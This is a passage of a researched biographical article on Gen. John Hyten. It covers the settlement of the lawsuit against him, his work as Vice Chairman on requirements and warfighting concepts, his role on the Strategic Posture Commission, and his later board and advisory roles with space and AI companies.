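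The ruling allowed the suit to continue. At that stage the judges had to assume that everything in Spletstoser's complaint was true, so they did not weigh her account against Hyten's. The 19th (2022) reported that she could pursue a civil trial unless the defendants took the case to the Supreme Court.

The case never went to trial, and no court decided whether the assault happened. In July 2023 the government agreed to pay Spletstoser $975,000, and on 13 July the district judge approved the settlement and dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring the same claims again (PacerMonitor's *Kathryn Spletstoser v. United States of America*). Hyten told CNN that the settlement was between the government and Spletstoser and that he had taken no part in the negotiations. Her lawyer, Ariel Solomon, said Spletstoser felt vindicated and argued that nobody pays close to a million dollars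 over a claim that doesn't worry them. The size of the payment suggests that the government saw a real risk in continuing, but it may have feared the cost and publicity of a trial as well as losing. The Justice Department declined to explain its reasons.

### An office without troops

Hyten became Vice Chairman on 21 November 2019. He outranked every American officer except the Chairman, Gen. Mark Milley, but he no longer commanded the nuclear forces or any other troops. The Vice Chairman advises, stands in for the Chairman, and sits on bodies such as the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the warhead stockpile with the Department of Energy.

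Senator Angus King of Maine told Hyten that his most solemn duty would be giving the president honest advice about military action. Hyten promised to do so, but then told King he didn't know enough law to say whether the United States should join the Law of the Sea treaty. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia pointed out that Hyten had endorsed joining in written answers three days earlier, and asked whether anyone had pressed him to soften his position. Hyten said nobody had. "I screwed up," he said, explaining that he had gone through the written answers too fast.

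In March 2018, Hyten told senators the time was not right for a separate space service. By his confirmation hearing, he supported a Space Force within the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy. He wanted its chief to join the Joint Chiefs but thought the service was too small for its own department and bureaucracy. Congress adopted that model when it created the Space Force.

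The Vice Chairman influences equipment most directly by chairing the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews the capabilities the services say they need. Hyten thought the council had often become too specific, and told senators that a requirement should describe "the capability not the widget". For example, the council might ask for a way to track a manoeuvring missile from launch to impact without dictating which satellite should do it. Engineers could then compare solutions, and a programme could change its design without reopening the requirement. Hyten credited his predecessor, Gen. Paul Selva, with starting the move towards less specific requirements.

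A service would normally develop a proposal before bringing it to the council for approval. By then, it already favoured a solution and had invested money in it. Hyten then had the council first issue directives setting out what the services needed to be able to do together, so that it could judge each proposal against a common standard. The weakness was that the council did not control the services' budgets. It could reject a requirement or tell a service what was missing, but the service still decided how much money to request.

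### The war game and the new concept

The directives came out of a new joint warfighting concept, which described how all the services would fight together against a major power. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had asked for one at the hearing because many existing concepts predated the 2018 defence strategy's focus on China and Russia. Hyten replied that planners were already trying to combine the regional commanders' separate war plans. The difficulty was fighting in several places at once under commanders whose powers differed.

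In July 2021 Hyten disclosed that an early version of the concept had failed badly in an October 2020 war game. The American side had assumed it could keep information flowing to all its forces, as it had since the 1991 Gulf War. The opposing team, which had studied American methods for years, cut off much of that information at the start and anticipated what the Americans would do. Hyten said the game also showed that massing ships, aircraft and troops in one place made them vulnerable to long-range missiles.

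The revised concept, called Expanded Maneuver, kept forces spread out while letting them combine their fire on a target. Hyten's council issued directives on four areas: striking from many places at once, supplying forces under attack, connecting commanders across the services, and keeping an information advantage. The game's details remain classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the defeat came from the concept and how much from the assumptions the designers gave each side. The diagnosis is still plausible, and senior officers rarely disclose that their own plan lost.

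The work on connecting commanders depended on software. The Pentagon wanted one service's sensors to guide another's weapons, with AI sorting the data and helping commanders decide what to do. Spreading forces out makes those connections more important, but the war game had shown what happens when an enemy breaks them. More data or better AI at headquarters won't help a unit that has lost contact, so a workable system has to let units carry on with old or partial information.

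Hyten had also told senators that the United States needed to lead in AI but had "not really done" the work of fitting it into its plans for military operations. He feared big mistakes, such as "giving command authority to a computer". AI should help people do the job better, he said, "but it cannot tell us what to do". His rule had been that AI must never start a nuclear war, and here he extended it to military command in general.

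### Speed, risk and secrecy

Hyten had argued since before his nomination that the Pentagon could no longer build things quickly. At Harvard in 2018, he said this worried him more than China or Russia did. His favourite example was the Minuteman, the land-based nuclear missile that Gen. Bernard Schriever's organisation developed around 1960. According to U.S. Strategic Command's transcript, Hyten said Schriever had built it in five years and deployed 800 for $2 billion, or about $17 billion in 2018 money. The planned replacement would have half as many missiles, cost $84 billion to $100 billion, and not be fully in service until 2035.

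On those figures, each new missile would cost roughly ten to twelve times as much as an original Minuteman. The comparison has two problems, though neither comes close to explaining a tenfold gap. Schriever's five years cover the rush to get the missile into service, but the Air Force did not finish deploying all 800 until the mid-1960s. Pentagon estimates for long programmes also usually include future inflation, and if Hyten's higher figures do, they exaggerate the difference.

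Hyten's comparison also relied on the claim that most of the infrastructure and command equipment already existed. In July 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the replacement, by then called Sentinel, to about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the figure it had approved in 2020, and expected a delay of several years. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and command facilities, and in 2025 the Air Force said it would have to dig largely new silos instead of reusing the old ones. Hyten was right that the programme was slow and expensive, but he had underestimated how much of the old system would need rebuilding.

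He gave two explanations for the loss of speed. The first was that officials no longer understood risk and were no longer willing to take it, while commercial companies had to take risks to keep up with their rivals. The second, which he gave at the confirmation hearing, was a lack of expertise. Twice in his career, he said, the Air Force had decided it didn't need its own engineers on land-based missiles and could leave the work to contractors. It then couldn't judge the contractors' work properly, and "you end up with the fox guarding the henhouse". Boeing had also just withdrawn from the competition for the new missile, leaving a single bidder, which Hyten said removed pressure on cost and schedule.

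The lack of engineers is the more useful explanation because it suggests something to fix. An organisation that can't tell a sensible risk from a foolish one has good reason to avoid both. Telling it to be bolder won't help much unless it has people who can understand a failed test and correct the design.

Hyten returned to the subject on 28 October 2021, at one of his last meetings with reporters. According to *Risk aversion and secrecy are costing US its military advantage* (Myers, 2021), he said he had first worked in 1986 on the computer system for tracking objects in space and had never managed to replace it. His biggest regret as Vice Chairman was failing to put into service a satellite network that could recover quickly from an attack. The design had existed for years, he said, but the country still relied on a few highly capable satellites, which he called "fat, juicy targets". China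 had spread its capabilities over hundreds of smaller ones.

This was largely the problem he had set out to solve with the Space Enterprise Vision in 2016. He had since led Strategic Command and chaired the requirements council, so he was criticising a system he had helped to run. But, as with the nuclear command network, he could set requirements but did not control the money or the contracts.

Hyten illustrated the fear of failure with a painting in the Pentagon of a rocket launch that had succeeded after thirteen failures. He complained that modern programmes could not start until everyone was sure they would work. He made the same point about hypersonic weapons, saying the United States had carried out nine tests in about five years while China had carried out hundreds. He was concerned with how many chances engineers had to learn from failure, which the test counts do indicate, though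 they don't show what each test attempted or whether it worked.

Hyten argued that the Pentagon classified far too much, especially about space, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Secrecy also kept people in different programmes from learning what the others were doing. But revealing a weapon helps an enemy prepare for it. Hyten wanted the government to reveal enough to deter an attack while protecting the details. Officials have to decide how much that is for each weapon, and they are easier to blame for releasing too much than for releasing nothing.

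Hyten served one two-year term and did not seek another, as the Associated Press (2023) noted. President Biden had not nominated a successor by late October 2021, and Hyten retired on 19 November with the post unfilled. The Senate confirmed Adm. Christopher Grady as Vice Chairman on 16 December.

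## What has Hyten done since leaving the military?

Hyten retired in November 2021 and joined the board of the Space Foundation, a non-profit, in April 2022. In June he began advising Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and C3 AI, which sells artificial intelligence software. By July he was serving on a commission that Congress had set up to review American nuclear strategy.

### The Strategic Posture Commission

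Congress created the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States in its annual defence bill for 2022. The commission's twelve members, from both parties, had to assess the threats facing the country, review its nuclear policy and forces, and "make recommendations to the President and Congress", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*. They also had to judge how far non-nuclear weapons help or harm stability. Their original deadline was the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Vice Chief Hyten Joins Commission Studying Strategic Posture*, but they kept meeting until August 2023 and reported that October.

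Madelyn Creedon, a former deputy head of the agency that builds American warheads, chaired the commission, with the former Republican senator Jon Kyl as vice chair. The other ten members included Hyten, the only one who had commanded the nuclear forces, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START. All twelve agreed to the final report, *America's Strategic Posture*, so outsiders cannot tell which of its conclusions Hyten pressed for and which he accepted as a compromise.

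The commission's central finding was that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, and was not prepared. The commission expected China to have roughly as many deployed warheads as the United States by the mid-2030s. Hyten, who had seen the build-up early, has said that China's new fields of missile silos were a closely held American secret until 2021, when civilian researchers spotted them in commercial satellite images.

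The commission rejected American planners' assumption that the nuclear force they had sized to deter Russia would also be enough to deter China. If the United States were fighting one, the other might take the chance to attack a neighbour, or the two might act together. The commission wanted enough conventional forces to defeat both at once, in Europe and Asia. Without them, it said, the country would have to rely more on nuclear weapons.

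The commission first wanted the government to finish its existing nuclear replacement programme, including new submarines, bombers, land-based missiles and warheads. Beyond that, it recommended buying more B-21 bombers, nuclear cruise missiles and Columbia-class submarines than planned, and preparing to load stored warheads back onto existing missiles. It also wanted nuclear weapons that the United States could base or send near Europe and Asia, some of them low-yield. Hyten had made a similar case for the low-yield submarine warhead, although the commission wanted a wider range of weapons. It gave no target for the total number of warheads.

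The commission recommended that Sentinel, the replacement for the current land-based missiles, carry several warheads per missile. This is in tension with Hyten's earlier defence of the land-based missiles, which he valued because an enemy would have to use up most of its arsenal to destroy the silos. Each missile then carried a single warhead, so an attacker firing two warheads at each silo to be sure of destroying it would use two to eliminate one. If each missile carried three, the same two warheads would eliminate three, making a first strike more attractive. The Obama administration decided in 2010 to put one warhead on each land-based missile partly for this reason. The commission also asked the Pentagon to study putting some of the new missiles on road vehicles, which would be harder to find, but that would require a different and probably more expensive system than the one the Air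 Force is building.

The commission wanted the replacement programme finished urgently, including nuclear command and control, which Hyten had begun to redesign at Strategic Command. It also recommended a more resilient set of satellites, which Hyten had been arguing for since at least 2016, and a space strategy with offensive and defensive elements. It gave AI less prominence, listing it with quantum computing and large-scale data analysis as technologies in which the United States should stay at the cutting edge to avoid being surprised and perhaps to strengthen its position.

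Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, objected that the commission had ignored how U.S. rivals would respond. They argued that if the United States deployed more warheads, Russia would probably do the same, and China might then expand further. The United States would then face more weapons and feel just as unprepared. They also said that the commission had proposed only a build-up. That is a little overstated, because the commission also supported measures to reduce the risk of war and research on verifying future treaties. But it wanted the government to settle its strategy for two rivals before working out what limits to negotiate, and it expected little from talks with Russia in the near term. Hyten had said in 2018 that the way to save money was to negotiate lower numbers with Russia.

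In an October 2023 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued that the United States did not need more weapons because its existing arsenal could deter both countries. Much of the disagreement is over what American weapons should target. If the United States plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, every new Chinese silo is another target, and the arsenal has to grow with China's. The number of silos matters much less if the United States only needs to be able to inflict unbearable damage in return, provided enough of its weapons survive. The commission endorsed the existing strategy, which includes targeting enemy forces, and much of its case for a larger arsenal depends on that choice.

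The commission did not estimate the cost of its recommendations. It recognised that American industry could not carry them all out and proposed, among other things, a third shipyard for nuclear-powered vessels. The Sentinel missile's later delays and cost increases made limited industrial capacity look like the most practical obstacle, because the government is struggling to build the missiles it has already ordered and cannot quickly build more.

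Hyten defended the commission's argument at a November conference in San Antonio after the report came out. He said that Russia and China were determined to undermine the post-Cold War international order, and that the United States had to be prepared for two nuclear peers. According to AFCEA's *United States Must Focus on Its Nuclear Deterrence*, he argued that deterrence means being able to impose costs on an adversary, and that the United States was falling short. Glaser, Acton and Fetter also think deterrence depends on imposing costs, but they think the United States can already impose enough.

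Congress received the report well. Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee (2023), opened a hearing on it that November by saying that the country had to deter two nuclear peers for the first time. Weeks later Congress ordered the Navy to develop a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would meet part of the commission's request for regional weapons. According to the opening statement at a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), progress since then "has been limited", while Russia and China had advanced "by leaps and bounds". New START, which limited how many warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, had expired the month before. Both countries could then legally load more warheads onto their missiles, which the commission had wanted the United States to be ready to do.

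### Space education and the Space Foundation

Hyten also works for Club for the Future, the charity that Blue Origin founded to interest schoolchildren in space. One of its projects flies their postcards to space and back. Blue Origin announced in June 2022 that Hyten would be the charity's executive director, and that he would meet students and educators and encourage young people to become scientists, engineers and explorers. His first engagements were a forum for Florida school officials at the company's rocket factory and the premiere of a NASA documentary about Black astronauts. Hyten said that his father's work on the Saturn V had made him dream of working on rockets, and that he wanted the next generation "to have similar dreams".

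The Space Foundation also runs education programmes, but is best known for the Space Symposium, a large annual conference in Colorado Springs for military officers, officials and companies. SpaceRef's *Space Foundation Announces New Members to its Board of Directors* listed Hyten among the new directors in April 2022, and he later became chairman. The Space Symposium's *Gen. John E. Hyten, USAF (Ret.)* listed both this role and his Club for the Future post when he joined a leaders' roundtable there in April 2026, and Space Foundation's *Gen John Hyten, USAF (Ret.)* still listed both in June.

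Both organisations have ties to the industry. Blue Origin created the first, and the board of the second includes executives from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Airbus, alongside scientists and former officials. Many of the companies represented on the foundation's board sell satellites, though the foundation itself does not, and they would gain from the higher military space spending that Hyten favours.

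### Advising companies

Hyten also advised Blue Origin's senior leaders on strategy. Federal law bars retired four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but they may work for its suppliers. Blue Origin was trying to become one of the military's main launch companies. In April 2025 the Space Force chose it, along with SpaceX and United Launch Alliance, to launch the military's most demanding missions. That December the company hired Tory Bruno, until then the head of United Launch Alliance, for a new national security group (Fortune, *Blue Origin names Tory Bruno to new national security group*, 2025). Hyten's calls for the country to replace satellites faster or deploy more of them would therefore also mean more business for launch companies. His 2026 biographies from the Space Foundation and its symposium mention Club for the Future but not the advisory role, so that role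 may have ended.

Hyten joined C3 AI's advisory board in June 2022 and became a special adviser to its chief executive, Thomas Siebel, in March 2023. The Air Force uses the company's software to predict when aircraft parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. Hyten had said that AI should have a significant role in every part of military operations, and C3 AI sells software for military use. He also said in 2018 that a machine must never make nuclear decisions, but maintenance software is far removed from those. Siebel stepped down as chief executive in September 2025, and Hyten's 2026 biographies do not mention the company.

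His newest role is chairman of a new strategic advisory board at Astranis, a San Francisco company that makes small communications satellites for high orbits. Astranis appointed him on 12 March 2026, when it had five satellites in orbit and more than $1 billion in commercial orders (Astranis, 2026). The Space Force had picked the company in 2025 as one of five to design small military communications satellites.

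Hyten said in the announcement that no other company was as well placed to lead a move to "smaller, proliferated space systems in higher orbits", in which many satellites share a job that a few large ones used to do. The remark is the clearest case of Hyten publicly promoting an employer's product. But he already supported the general idea while still in the military. The announcement also quotes his refusal in 2017, as head of Strategic Command, to support any more large, vulnerable satellites.

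The words "in higher orbits" are newer. In 2018 Hyten wanted satellites in low orbit to track hypersonic missiles, because a sensor needs to be fairly close to follow a dim, moving object. But a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, can serve roughly a third of the Earth, while a low satellite passes over any given place in minutes, so continuous coverage takes many of them. Astranis advertises this advantage with the line "The higher you go, the fewer satellites you need".

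For a military customer, that advantage is also a risk. A large network can survive an attack because the enemy has to disable many satellites, but an operator that needs only a few may buy only a few. Small satellites are cheap enough that the Space Force could buy more high-orbit ones than it strictly needs, or keep spares ready, and Hyten's argument for them is strongest if it deliberately pays for that extra capacity.

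The company also credits Hyten with having "kicked off the current wave" of small satellite networks, which gives him too much credit. He was an early and senior advocate of the idea inside the military, but commercial companies were already planning such networks. SpaceX announced its plan for thousands of internet satellites in January 2015, when Hyten had been head of Air Force Space Command for five months and had not yet published the Space Enterprise Vision.
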